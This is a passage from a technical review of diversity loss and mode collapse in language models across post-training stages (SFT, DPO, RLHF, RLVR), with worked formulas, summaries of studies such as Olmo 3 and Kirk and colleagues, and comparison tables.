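| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 2.51 | 0.62 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.96 | 0.73 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Diversity rises at first because hiking, the most common state, has the lowest reward, and a weaker penalty lets probability move from it to the others. Diversity falls once hiking becomes rare. The effective state count then levels off at 1.75, because museums and baking have equal rewards and stay at their reference ratio of 3 to 1.

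A tiny difference in reward would remove that floor. If baking had a reward of 0.22, its share would reach 0.71 at β = 0.01 and nearly 1 at β = 0.001. Exact ties are rare in RLHF because reward models produce continuous scores, but they are normal in RLVR, where every correct answer typically gets the same reward.

Under the same formula, every response with a non-zero reference probability keeps a non-zero probability at the optimum. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that the penalty therefore prevents mode collapse, but the remaining probability can be very small. In the example with an effective count of 1.09, the rarer state appears only about once in 55 responses.

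### Why the reward gives no credit for variety

Because a reward model scores one response at a time, it gives a hiking suggestion the same score whether the language model always suggests hiking or does so once in fifty responses. Variety is a property of the whole distribution of responses, so no function of a single response can measure it.

The expected reward, Σ p(y) r(y), is also linear in the probabilities, so a mixture of responses can never score higher than the best response in it. If two responses both score 1, a model that always gives one of them has the same expected reward as a model that alternates between them.

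Any credit for variety in the standard objective must therefore come from the penalty, which can be split into two parts:

−KL(p ‖ p_ref) = H(p) + Σ p(y) ln p_ref(y)

The first part is an entropy bonus, and the second is a penalty on responses that are rare in the reference model. The bonus is weak when β is small. As *GIST* (2026) shows for RLVR, a model falls short of the best possible J by exactly β × KL(p ‖ p*). If the optimum divides evenly between two tied states, a model that always gives one of them loses 0.05 × ln 2 = 0.035 at β = 0.05 and 0.0007 at β = 0.001. So even when the optimum is varied, reaching it raises J only a little.

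A training objective rewards variety directly only if the score for a response depends on what else the model produces. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, divide each reward by the share of sampled responses that reached the same outcome. If all eight sampled answers are correct, and six use one method and two use another, a reward of 1 becomes 1.33 for each answer using the common method and 4 for each using the rare one.

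### A concentrated target

Researchers disagree about whether collapse comes from the optimum of the training objective or from the way training approaches it. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) argues that it comes from the optimum, so a better optimization algorithm would not prevent it. Small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, and when the KL penalty weight β is about 0.001, the optimum is effectively a single solution. When rewards are equal, the optimum keeps any imbalance in the reference model, so lowering β does not make rare correct answers more likely relative to common ones.

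To change which responses the objective favors, GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good responses that the reference model rarely gives. Two responses are equally likely at the optimum when r + β ln p_ref is the same for both. In the table's example at β = 0.05, baking would need an extra reward of 0.05 × ln 3 = 0.055 to be as likely as museums. They report that this method increased diversity without reducing quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

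The argument is convincing when rewards differ. When rewards are equal, it explains why outputs stay as uneven as they were in the reference model, but not why they would become more uneven. If every correct answer gets a reward of 1 and every wrong answer gets 0, the optimum approaches the reference model's distribution over correct answers as β falls. The effective count among correct answers should then stay the same, so if it falls, something else must be responsible.

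Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute the loss of diversity to the direction of the divergence instead. Reinforcement learning implicitly minimizes KL(p ‖ p*), where p is the model's distribution and p* is the target. This heavily penalizes responses that are improbable under the target but only lightly penalizes missing some probable ones. The direction can matter when training stops early or the model cannot match the target, but it doesn't change the optimum, because the divergence is zero only when p equals p*.

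### Early leads that grow

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, study RLVR with β = 0, where the objective rewards all correct answers equally. They argue that the model's probability still drifts towards some correct answers over others because training is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from its own sampled responses. A more common correct answer appears more often in the sample and gets more reinforcement.

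Sinha and colleagues express this as an equation. Suppose each state has its own adjustable score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward, then

rate of change of ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where aᵢ is the state's reward minus the model's current average reward. For two correct states this becomes a × (pᵢ − pⱼ), so the leader pulls further ahead as long as some responses are still wrong.

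Suppose two correct methods start with probabilities 0.30 and 0.20, and one wrong state has the remaining 0.50. Integrating the equation shows that by the time the wrong state has fallen to 0.01, the leading method's share of correct answers has grown from 60% to about 83%, and the effective count among correct answers has fallen from 1.96 to about 1.6, even though the two methods always had the same reward.

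Sampling noise can make one output dominate even when none starts ahead. Lochab and colleagues trained a small artificial model with three correct outputs, using GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that compares each reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. A correct output that started ahead ended with most of the probability, but an arbitrary one came to dominate when all outputs started equal. The second result is good evidence for amplification, because neither the reward nor the starting model favoured the output that came to dominate. A state that has become rare also has difficulty recovering, because it is seldom sampled. With groups of eight, a state with a probability of 0.01 appears in only 8% of groups.

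Sinha and colleagues found similar behaviour on a grid with four equally rewarded regions. GRPO put most of its probability on one region despite an entropy bonus, while their version with scaled rewards covered all four. But scaling the rewards changes both the optimum and the training dynamics, so its success doesn't show which of the two caused the collapse.

They also go too far in claiming that collapse is inevitable whatever the optimization algorithm. The extra factor of pᵢ comes from taking gradient steps on softmax scores. If an update instead multiplied each probability by exp(ηr), where η is the step size, and then rescaled, tied states would keep their original ratio. Adding a KL penalty also changes the objective so that it has a unique optimum. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) limits its proof of collapse to training without that penalty, as do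 d'Aliberti and colleagues in their model of competing solution methods.

Evidence from real language models is less direct. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes (epochs) through the training problems. Between epochs 5 and 20, average accuracy on two benchmarks with one attempt per problem rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Amplification predicts this continued narrowing after accuracy levels off. However, the figures count solved problems, not solution methods, so they don't show that the effective count among correct answers fell.

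Two other studies add mechanisms that the simple equation omits. According to *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025), lowering the probability of a wrong token also concentrates the distribution, because most of the freed probability goes to tokens that were already likely. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) shows that a language model's representations of different texts are often similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in another. Reinforcing a token in one context can therefore make it more likely in others, which could narrow outputs across prompts as well as within them.

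### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, compare the optimum with how divided people are. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the share of people who prefer response 1 to response 2 is

e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

A model that matched these preferences would give each response a probability proportional to e^r. The RLHF optimum does this only if β = 1 and the reference model is uniform over all valid responses, and no real language model is uniform in this way.

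If 51% of people prefer one of two responses and the reference model gives both equal probability, the optimum gives the preferred response 69% of the time when the penalty weight β is 0.05, and always gives it when there is no penalty. The reference model's probabilities can also outweigh people's preferences. If they are 99 to 1 for one response and people are evenly divided, the optimum stays at 99 to 1. Xiao and colleagues call the near-total loss of minority preferences "preference collapse".

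They sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the reference models often favoured one response almost completely, while the reward models were more evenly divided. They suspect that much of the imbalance comes from length, because a longer text has a lower total probability. Each response is also a single text, and a large imbalance between two texts doesn't imply one between the states they belong to.

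In theory, a model trained with an entropy bonus instead of the KL penalty would match people's preferences exactly, but OPT-1.3B stopped producing natural language when trained this way. Compared with standard RLHF, a version that keeps the reference model as a filter against meaningless text reduced the measured mismatch with the reward model by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

Whether a mismatch is a defect depends on what the model is used for. A simulated survey should reproduce a 51–49 split, but an assistant that gives the more popular answer more than 51% of the time may be doing what its users want.

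### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the problem to the annotators, who they argue prefer familiar text even when it is no better. They model the reward as true quality plus α ln p_ref(y), with noise. Putting this into the optimum gives

p*(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

If α is positive, responses of equal quality no longer keep their reference ratio. With α = β, the exponent is 2, so a ratio of 3 to 1 becomes 9 to 1. The effective count of the two states falls from 1.75 to 1.38.

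Zhang and colleagues estimated α from 6,874 pairs of responses in HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Both responses in each pair had the same correctness rating. The response to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to have a higher helpfulness rating, with an estimated α of 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using GLM 4.5 Base.

This is good evidence of a correlation, but correctness is only one part of quality. Typical text may also be clearer, in which case some of the estimated "bias" is a reasonable preference. The estimate also doesn't give the exponent directly, because it uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole response. If the two were interchangeable, an α of 0.57 at β = 0.05 would give an exponent of 12.4. For responses of 100 tokens each, the exponent would be only 1.11, assuming the ratings and rewards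 were on the same scale.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward would preserve the annotators' bias, so collecting more of the same ratings wouldn't remove it. Typicality bias can't directly explain narrowing in RLVR, where a program assigns the reward, though the reference model may have inherited the bias from earlier training.

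### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations are partly compatible. Typicality bias would create reward gaps, and the optimal policy would turn those gaps into large differences in probability. Typicality bias and on-policy amplification also tend to favour the same state, the reference model's most common one, so we can't tell from the final distribution which was responsible.

A researcher with access to the reward model can separate them by scoring responses from each state. If rewards are nearly constant within states, the optimum predicts that

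change in ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) from the reference model to the trained model = (rᵢ − rⱼ)/β

Changes that follow this line across many pairs of states would support GX-Chen and colleagues' account. If the probabilities of states with equal rewards diverge, the cause is more likely to be on-policy amplification. The probabilities should then keep diverging after the average reward has levelled off, and different states should become dominant in repeated runs when the states start out equally likely.

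If typicality bias contributes to the narrowing, the reward should rise with ln p_ref among responses that independent judges consider equally good in every respect, and subtracting that part of the reward and retraining should reduce the narrowing. To test for preference collapse, the researcher can keep the reward fixed and train from several reference models. The final odds should follow each reference model's odds, even where people prefer the response that the reference model makes less likely.

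The baseline for all these tests has to be the reference model, not the base model, because none of these explanations covers the diversity lost during SFT, which has no reward term.

The clearest test would use requests with a short list of valid answers. A researcher could train a base model to choose an integer from 1 to 30, with a reward of 1 for every valid integer and a KL penalty towards the base model, then calculate the probabilities exactly, as Ansari did. Because no annotator is involved and every valid integer gets the same reward, the optimum preserves the base model's probability ratios between them. For Qwen2.5-7B, the effective count should stay at 28.9. A large fall would point to the training dynamics, and to amplified sampling noise in particular if repeated runs favoured different integers.

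## How large is the measured loss, and at which training stage does it occur?

In the most complete stage-by-stage study so far, post-training removed about two thirds of the variety in repeated answers. Nearly all of that loss came at SFT in one branch of the model family, while SFT and DPO both contributed in the other. Other studies attribute the loss to RLHF, DPO or SFT, partly because they compared different stages on different tasks.

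### From SFT to RLHF

Kirk and colleagues published their comparison of SFT and RLHF at ICLR 2024. Their models are old now, but few later studies isolate the step from SFT to RLHF as cleanly.

Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's base model LLaMA 7B on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, which produced a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 comparisons between summaries and used it to turn the SFT model into an RLHF model. Each model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1. They scored these summaries by their share of distinct word sequences (adjusted for length), their average embedding distance, and a natural language inference (NLI) measure that rises when responses contradict each other and falls when they entail each other. None of these measures sorts responses into states, so the results can't be converted into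 effective state counts.

For repeated summaries of one post, the RLHF model was much less diverse than the SFT model, as measured by word sequences and embeddings. Both measures also showed a loss of diversity across summaries of different posts, but it was much smaller. The NLI measure showed no meaningful difference in either comparison.

The loss across posts is more surprising because different posts should lead to different summaries. To test whether the reward model's preferences alone could explain it, Kirk and colleagues also tried best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks one. Across posts, the picked summaries were about as varied in wording and embeddings as the SFT model's, or more so, so the reward model's preferences are not enough to explain the loss. However, best-of-16 sampling can make a summary at most 16 times as likely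 as it was under the SFT model, whereas RLHF has no such limit. The difference in diversity may therefore come from how far each method moves the outputs from the SFT model's.

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with OPT, an older family of Meta models, at several sizes, and found the same pattern of losses after RLHF. But in initial tests on instruction following, they saw no meaningful difference in diversity between the models. They suspect that their measures work poorly on long answers, and the RLHF models tended to write longer ones. Even if they are right, summarization is the only task with a clear result.

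They also found that a stronger KL penalty made repeated summaries less diverse. This is odd, because the penalty pulls the model towards the more diverse SFT model. At the optimum of the training objective, a strong enough penalty would restore all of the SFT model's diversity, so the trend would eventually have to reverse. Either the penalties they tried were too weak to show this, or training stopped well short of the optimum.

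Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also saw the entropy of responses fall continuously during training in much larger models, with about 25 and 150 billion parameters. But their rewards came partly from programs that checked mathematical answers and code, so the fall does not show the effect of human feedback alone.

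### Tokens and whole outputs

In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues measured the diversity of next-token predictions and whole outputs after each training stage, and found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) summarize earlier work as showing that SFT reduces token-level diversity, while DPO and RLHF cause a large drop in output diversity.

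The stage measurements in *The Alignment Tax* only partly fit this summary. They track Mistral-7B through SFT and DPO to the chat model Zephyr, using ten responses to each question.

| Stage | Next-token entropy (nats) | Questions with only one state in ten responses |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.175 | 0.0% |
| SFT | 1.055 | 1.5% |
| DPO | 0.776 | 4.0% |

DPO reduced token entropy by more than twice as much as SFT did, so SFT was not the main source of the token-level loss in this pipeline. The paper concludes that DPO, not SFT, causes the collapse in whole outputs. The last column supports that only weakly, since the rate rose by 1.5 points at SFT and by 2.5 at DPO.

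The share of questions with only one state is also a poor measure of moderate narrowing. If a model's dominant-mode share on a question is 0.2, ten responses will almost never all fall into that state. If training raises the dominant-mode share to 0.6, the chance that all ten do is still only 0.6¹⁰ = 0.6%. At 0.9, it is 35%. A large loss at SFT could therefore leave the last column almost unchanged.

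The share of questions with only one state varies widely between models. It was 0.5% for Tülu 3 after SFT, DPO and RLVR, and 28.5% for the tuned Qwen3-14B, whose base model had a rate of 1.0%. The share also depends heavily on the rule used to sort answers into states. In a larger test with 790 questions, 40% had only one state when the rule compared word pairs, and 79% did when it compared embeddings.

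### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the training method from that of the data. They tested 13 published versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model, three stages each of the Think and Instruct branches, and six "RL-Zero" models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The 15 tasks included summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. They collected 16 responses per prompt from each model and removed the Think models' reasoning so that only the final answers counted.

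All three branches used RLVR rather than RLHF for reinforcement learning. DPO was the only stage that used preference pairs, and GPT models had judged some of those in the Instruct branch. The study therefore provides strong evidence about post-training in general, but little about human feedback.

The table shows changes in average embedding distance, in percentage points of the base model's value, averaged over the 15 tasks.

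| Branch | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

The average distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8, so 16 answers from a finished model were about as varied as two completely dissimilar answers.

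The Vendi score fell by 47%, and embedding distance fell by roughly 65%. The two figures differ partly because a set of identical answers has a distance of 0 but a Vendi score of 1. Subtracting 1 from each Vendi score gives a fall from 2.4 to 0.8, or two thirds.

The figure of −38 for Instruct's SFT stage compares the Instruct SFT model with the base model. But the Instruct branch starts from the Think SFT model, which had already lost 62 points, so the Instruct SFT stage itself raised diversity from 38% of the base value to 62%. SFT can therefore either reduce or increase diversity.

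DPO removed 23 of the remaining 62 points in Instruct (37%) and only 4 of the remaining 38 in Think (11%). Instruct had more diversity left to lose, but that doesn't fully explain the larger drop, because DPO also removed a larger share of what remained. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that when a model's outputs have already narrowed, the preferred and rejected responses both resemble its usual answer, so DPO has little difference between them to train on.

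### Data, format and method

Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's early loss to its SFT data, about 2.3 million worked solutions from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct data came from a wider range of sources. This explanation is plausible because SFT trains a model to imitate its examples. However, the Instruct data also has no reasoning traces and includes examples of calling software functions, and the two branches started from different models. Showing that the number of sources matters would require varying it while keeping the prompts, format and starting model the same.

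Reasoning before answering does not explain the loss of diversity. Making the Think models skip their reasoning lowered accuracy by 18% on GSM8K and by 32% on a set of geometry problems, but hardly changed the diversity of the answers. Stories were a small exception, with a rise of 0.046 in embedding distance.

The RL-Zero models changed little in other ways too, which probably explains part of their result, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless to diversity. On GSM8K, the base model solved 56% of problems at the first attempt, the RL-Zero models 50% to 61%, Instruct 80% and Think 93%. Judges preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's only about half the time, but preferred those of Think and Instruct more than 97% of the time.

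RL-Zero models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, while those rewarded for writing working code kept 88%.

RL-Zero kept much more diversity than Think and Instruct, and the obvious difference is that it skipped SFT and DPO. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that removing the KL penalty, as in RL-Zero, could help preserve diversity, but the RLVR stages of Think and Instruct had no KL penalty either, so its absence can't explain the gap.

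They also describe the similar endpoints of Think and Instruct as a "floor" that depends little on the training data. Two branches that share an SFT stage are weak evidence for a general floor. Training on other data or at a larger scale might lead to a different endpoint.

### What the averages hide

A stage's average effect on diversity does not reliably predict its effect on any one task. Instruct's RLVR stage reduced diversity by only 5 points on average, but by 37 on GSM8K. DPO slightly increased Think's diversity on three mathematics and programming tasks.

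The finished models' Vendi scores were only 1.3 on GSM8K and 1.4 on algebra. Such low scores are partly expected, because school mathematics problems have one correct answer and the researchers had removed Think's reasoning. The losses are more concerning on tasks where people would give different answers. Think lost 78% of the base model's diversity on PRISM, a set of conversations about contested topics. On stories, the Vendi score fell from 6.9 to about 2.6 in both branches.

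For stories, the result also depends on the measure. Think's embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while its score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Judged by word sequences alone, the stories would seem more than three times as varied after post-training. Karouzos and colleagues interpret this as varied wording around similar content. The base model may also have repeated itself within stories, which would lower its word-sequence score without making the stories resemble each other.

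Embeddings could also miss some of the narrowing. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a workshop paper, found that the emotional arcs and types of opening in stories became less varied even in models whose training was meant to preserve diversity. It argues that earlier work judged such training by word and embedding measures, which don't capture these patterns.

### Lost errors and lost alternatives

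Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. To estimate how much, Karouzos and colleagues took six tasks with checkable answers and calculated the average embedding distance twice, once over all responses (Dₐ) and once over the correct ones (D_c). The share of the loss that remains among correct answers is

(D_c before − D_c after) / (Dₐ before − Dₐ after)

For example, if Dₐ falls from 0.30 to 0.10 and D_c falls from 0.20 to 0.08, the share is 0.12/0.20 = 60%.

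| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable constraints) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three tasks) | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | Less than 10% |

By this estimate, most of the diversity loss on instructions and mathematics came from a narrower range of correct answers, while nearly all of the loss on HumanEval came from removing errors.

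The split is approximate because D_c can only be computed for prompts with at least two correct responses. The base model often fails hard problems, so its D_c covers an easier set of problems than the tuned models' does. If easy problems have less varied solutions, D_c understates the diversity of the base model's correct answers, and therefore how much they narrow after tuning.

The Vendi scores of correct answers have a similar problem, because the score tends to rise with the number of responses. The base model scored 1.7 with about 8.5 correct answers per prompt. Think and Instruct scored between 1.3 and 1.6 on most tasks, with about 15 correct answers per prompt on GSM8K. If every pair of responses were equally similar, a score of 1.7 for 8 responses would correspond to about 1.9 for 15, so the true gap is probably larger than the published one.

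General-purpose text embeddings may also miss differences between programs. Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of correct programs and report an average distance of 0.53 for Think on HumanEval and 0.89 for the base and RL-Zero models on MBPP. Because the benchmarks differ, the lower figure for Think doesn't establish that its correct programs are less diverse.

### Sixteen responses at temperature 0.6

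The number of responses affects the measures in this study differently. The average distance between pairs of responses is unbiased at any sample size, so drawing more than 16 responses would make the estimated losses in embedding distance more precise but wouldn't systematically raise or lower them.

The Vendi score would change if, for example, every pair of the base model's answers had a distance of 0.32 and every pair of the tuned model's had a distance of 0.12.

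| Responses | Base model's Vendi score | Tuned model's Vendi score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 54% |
| 160 | 9.4 | 2.6 | 72% |

Real answers aren't all equally far apart, but the effect generally runs in the same direction. The fall from 3.4 to 1.8 was measured on samples of 16, and larger samples would probably show a greater loss.

The sampling settings (temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95) also suppress rare answers, so an answer that DPO reduced from 5% to 1% might hardly appear in samples taken before or after DPO. All 13 models are the same size and come from one family, so the percentages are not estimates for post-training in general.

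### Final answers under RLVR

Mathematical problems are convenient for this research because the final answer can be used directly as a state. The studies in this part concern RLVR, so they are not evidence about RLHF.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, drew 256 responses per question from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math and Qwen2.5-3B, before and after RLVR. Output entropy consistently fell after training. On a 500-problem test set, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 60.6% to 74.2%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts barely changed, from 97.2% to 97.0%.

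Part of the fall in entropy may come from the model making fewer mistakes. For example, if a model's accuracy rises from 60% to 75% and its mistakes stay evenly divided among ten wrong answers, the effective count of final answers falls from 4.9 to 3.1.

In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) found a loss that better accuracy doesn't explain as easily. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base with GRPO and kept a running count of the different final answers to each training question, treating mathematically equivalent answers as the same. They compared this with the count for an equal number of responses from the same model before GRPO.

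RLVR produced fewer different answers on average, even on questions the model had not yet solved. If all the sampled answers to a question are wrong, they get the same reward, so GRPO does not favour any of them. The model's answers to unsolved questions would therefore stay much the same unless training on other questions affected them. Song and colleagues conclude that narrowing the answers to solved questions also narrows the answers to unsolved ones. During RLVR, the model eventually solved fewer training questions than the starting model did with the same number of samples.

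The evidence for this spread is good but not conclusive. The trained model and the starting model solve different questions, so they leave different questions unsolved. Comparing them on questions that neither solved would be a cleaner test.

Kim and colleagues propose a similar mechanism, in which easier questions guide the training and the model gets worse at the hardest ones. One piece of their evidence is weak. The base model had answered 18 test questions correctly between one and four times each in 256 attempts, and 3 of these had no correct answers after RLVR. But even if the model hasn't changed, a question with a true success rate of 2 in 256 has a 13% chance of producing no correct answers in 256 new attempts, so chance alone would produce about two or three such results among 18 such questions.

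Some reasoning models may lose diversity before reinforcement learning. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* reports that supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy on the first attempt but quickly lowered the chance that at least one of many attempts would be correct, and that reinforcement learning did not restore it. The paper attributes the drop to probability converging on one line of reasoning and one final answer.

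Token entropy can be misleading here too. *The Alignment Tax* cites an analysis in which RLVR increased token-level entropy but reduced answer-level entropy.

### Results that point the other way

In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) argues that RLHF does not add to the formulaic style of language models. Mahapatra counts 24 stylistic features, such as headers, bullet points, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", in 1,000 outputs from each model, then divides each feature's frequency by its frequency in a reference collection of mostly human writing. A ratio of 1 means the model uses the feature as often as the reference text does. The table gives the average ratio for four pairs of models.

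| Model | Base | Tuned | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | +138% | 0.46 |

The average ratio more than doubled in three of the four pairs. Mahapatra concludes from the high p-values that tuning doesn't make the distortion worse, but a high p-value doesn't show that there is no effect. The test had little power because a few features dominate the averages. The tuned OLMo model used headers about 2,100 times as often as the reference text, and that ratio makes up more than four fifths of the model's average if all 24 features have equal weight.

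The study also can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of instruction tuning. Mahapatra describes the two tuned Llama models as having had both, but compares them only with base models. Showing that RLHF adds nothing to the loss would require testing the same Llama models after SFT but before RLHF.

Even a convincing result on these features would not contradict Kirk and colleagues, because how often a model uses headers differs from how much its answers vary. For example, a model could match human writers on all 24 features and still suggest a hike every time.

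The Llama-3.1-8B base model used "delve into" about 178 times as often as the reference text, more than any other model in the study. Its training data may have contained a lot of chatbot text. If so, the base model already showed some of the usual signs of tuning, and comparing it with the tuned model would understate the effect of tuning.

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) gives stronger contrary evidence. It counts how many responses differ in a way that matters for the task, a measure it calls functional diversity. Further training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and GRPO did not cause functional diversity to collapse, and sometimes raised it.

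That study's result shows that further preference training doesn't always narrow a tuned model's answers, but it doesn't rule out a loss of diversity in the first round. The starting model had already been through Meta's post-training, so much of the available diversity may have been lost before the experiment began, as in Olmo 3's Think branch, where DPO and RLVR also changed little after SFT.

### Which results are comparable

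The table lists the studies that report enough detail to compare. "None" means the measure uses similarities or frequencies without sorting responses into states.

| Study | Training stage | State definition | Responses per prompt | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | SFT to RLHF | None | 16 | Embedding distance, distinct word sequences | Large fall per prompt, smaller fall across prompts |
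| Karouzos and colleagues, Think | Base to SFT, DPO, RLVR | None | 16 | Embedding distance, in points of the base value | −62, −4, +4 |
| Karouzos and colleagues, Instruct | Base to SFT, DPO, RLVR | None | 16 | Same | −38, −23, −5 |
| Karouzos and colleagues, RL-Zero | Base to RLVR | None | 16 | Same | −7 |
| Karouzos and colleagues, Think and Instruct | Base to finished model | None | 16 | Vendi score | About 3.4 to 1.8 |
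| *The Alignment Tax*, Zephyr | Base to SFT, then DPO | Shared word pairs | 10 | Questions with one state | 0.0% to 1.5%, then 4.0% |
| *The Alignment Tax*, Qwen3-14B | Base to finished model | Shared word pairs | 10 | Questions with one state | 1.0% to 28.5% |
| Kim and colleagues | Before and after RLVR | Sampled outputs to one question | 256 | Entropy | Consistent fall |
| Song and colleagues | During RLVR | Mathematically equivalent final answers | 8 per pass, added up | Number of different answers | Fewer than the starting model, even on unsolved questions |
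| Mahapatra | Base to finished model | None | 1,000 outputs in total | Style features relative to reference text | −14% to +1,194%, none significant |

The embedding-distance rows from Karouzos and colleagues are directly comparable with each other because they use the same base model, prompts and sampling settings. The Vendi score measures the same responses on a different scale, so its percentage loss isn't comparable with the losses in those rows.

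The two rows from *The Alignment Tax* use the same rule and the same number of responses. One finished model collapsed far more often than the other, but the models differ in size, data and training, so the gap can't be attributed to a particular training stage.

Kirk et al. and Karouzos et al. both used embedding distance with 16 responses, but only the direction of their results is comparable because they used different temperatures and starting points. Kirk et al. measured the loss that occurred after SFT, whereas most of the loss in Think had occurred by the end of SFT. The two RLVR studies are also comparable only in direction, because Kim et al. sampled fixed models, while Song et al. accumulated answers from a model that kept changing.

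Measurements from token probabilities don't fit in the table either. Ansari's exact counts for random integers and the branching factors of Yang and colleagues compare base models with finished ones, so they show the total loss but not the stage at which it occurs. Wright and colleagues compared only tuned systems.

No row gives an effective state count immediately before and after RLHF. The best evidence on that step is the comparison by Kirk and colleagues, but it covers short summaries from small models and doesn't count states.

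## Does a lower count mean that something useful was lost?

When the effective state count falls, a model's responses have become concentrated on fewer states. The count doesn't measure whether the states that became rare were useful, so the model may be producing fewer mistakes, fewer good alternatives or fewer of both.

### Narrowing that users want

Errors and gibberish raise entropy because there are usually many more ways to be wrong than to be right. Shypula and colleagues compared three Llama 3.1 models at a range of temperatures. The base model's programs looked the most varied by embedding distance, but very few of them ran. In the Olmo 3 study, nearly all the variety lost on one set of short programs came from removing errors.

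Narrowing can also help when none of the responses is a mistake. Suppose a user asks whether a claim is true and the model's probability for it is 80%. A commenter under janus's 2022 post on mode collapse argued that the model should answer "Probably" every time, not "Yes" in 80% of samples and "No" in 20%. This change lowers the entropy from 0.50 nats to 0 and the effective state count from 1.65 to 1. But someone who asks once gets a better answer, because every response now states the uncertainty that previously showed only in the spread across samples.

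A model that always gives the same fair summary of both sides of a contested question has an effective state count of 1, and so does a model that always argues for the same side.

### Narrowing that costs something

Some requests call for an arbitrary choice, and a model that always makes the same one fails at the task. If a teacher asks the tuned Qwen3-4B each morning to pick a number from 1 to 30 to decide which pupil answers first, the same pupil will go first on about 98% of days, according to Ansari's figures.

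In creative work, how much a lower count matters depends on what other users receive, because a good joke may become worthless with repetition. Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT for 1,008 jokes in 2023, and over 90% of the responses were the same 25 jokes. A model's lower variety can also carry over into what people write themselves. Padmakumar and He, cited by Shypula and colleagues, found that essays written with help from an RLHF-tuned model were less diverse than those written with help from a base model.

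Narrowing can also reduce the benefit of repeated attempts at hard problems. d'Aliberti and colleagues drew 32 responses to each problem in six mathematics sets, before and after training with Dr. GRPO, a variant of the RLVR algorithm GRPO. The share of problems solved at least once fell from 87.5% to 76.7% on AMC23 and from 62.8% to 54.6% on OlympiadBench. It fell slightly on two other sets and rose slightly on the remaining two. With MaxRL, an algorithm that gives correct answers more weight when they are rare, the share on AMC23 was 85.0%. Whether RLVR causes a loss, and how large it is, therefore depends on the training algorithm and the problems.

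### Simulated populations

Researchers who use a model in place of human subjects need its answers to vary as people's answers do, which requires more than a varied set of answers. Suppose ten people each associate the word "chalk" with a different colour and give that colour every time they are asked. Another ten people have no settled association and pick at random from the same ten colours each time. The pooled effective count is 10 for both groups, but only the people in the first group differ from one another.

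Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, therefore compared the variation within simulated individuals with the variation across the whole simulated population. They tested ten open models on two tasks with existing human data:

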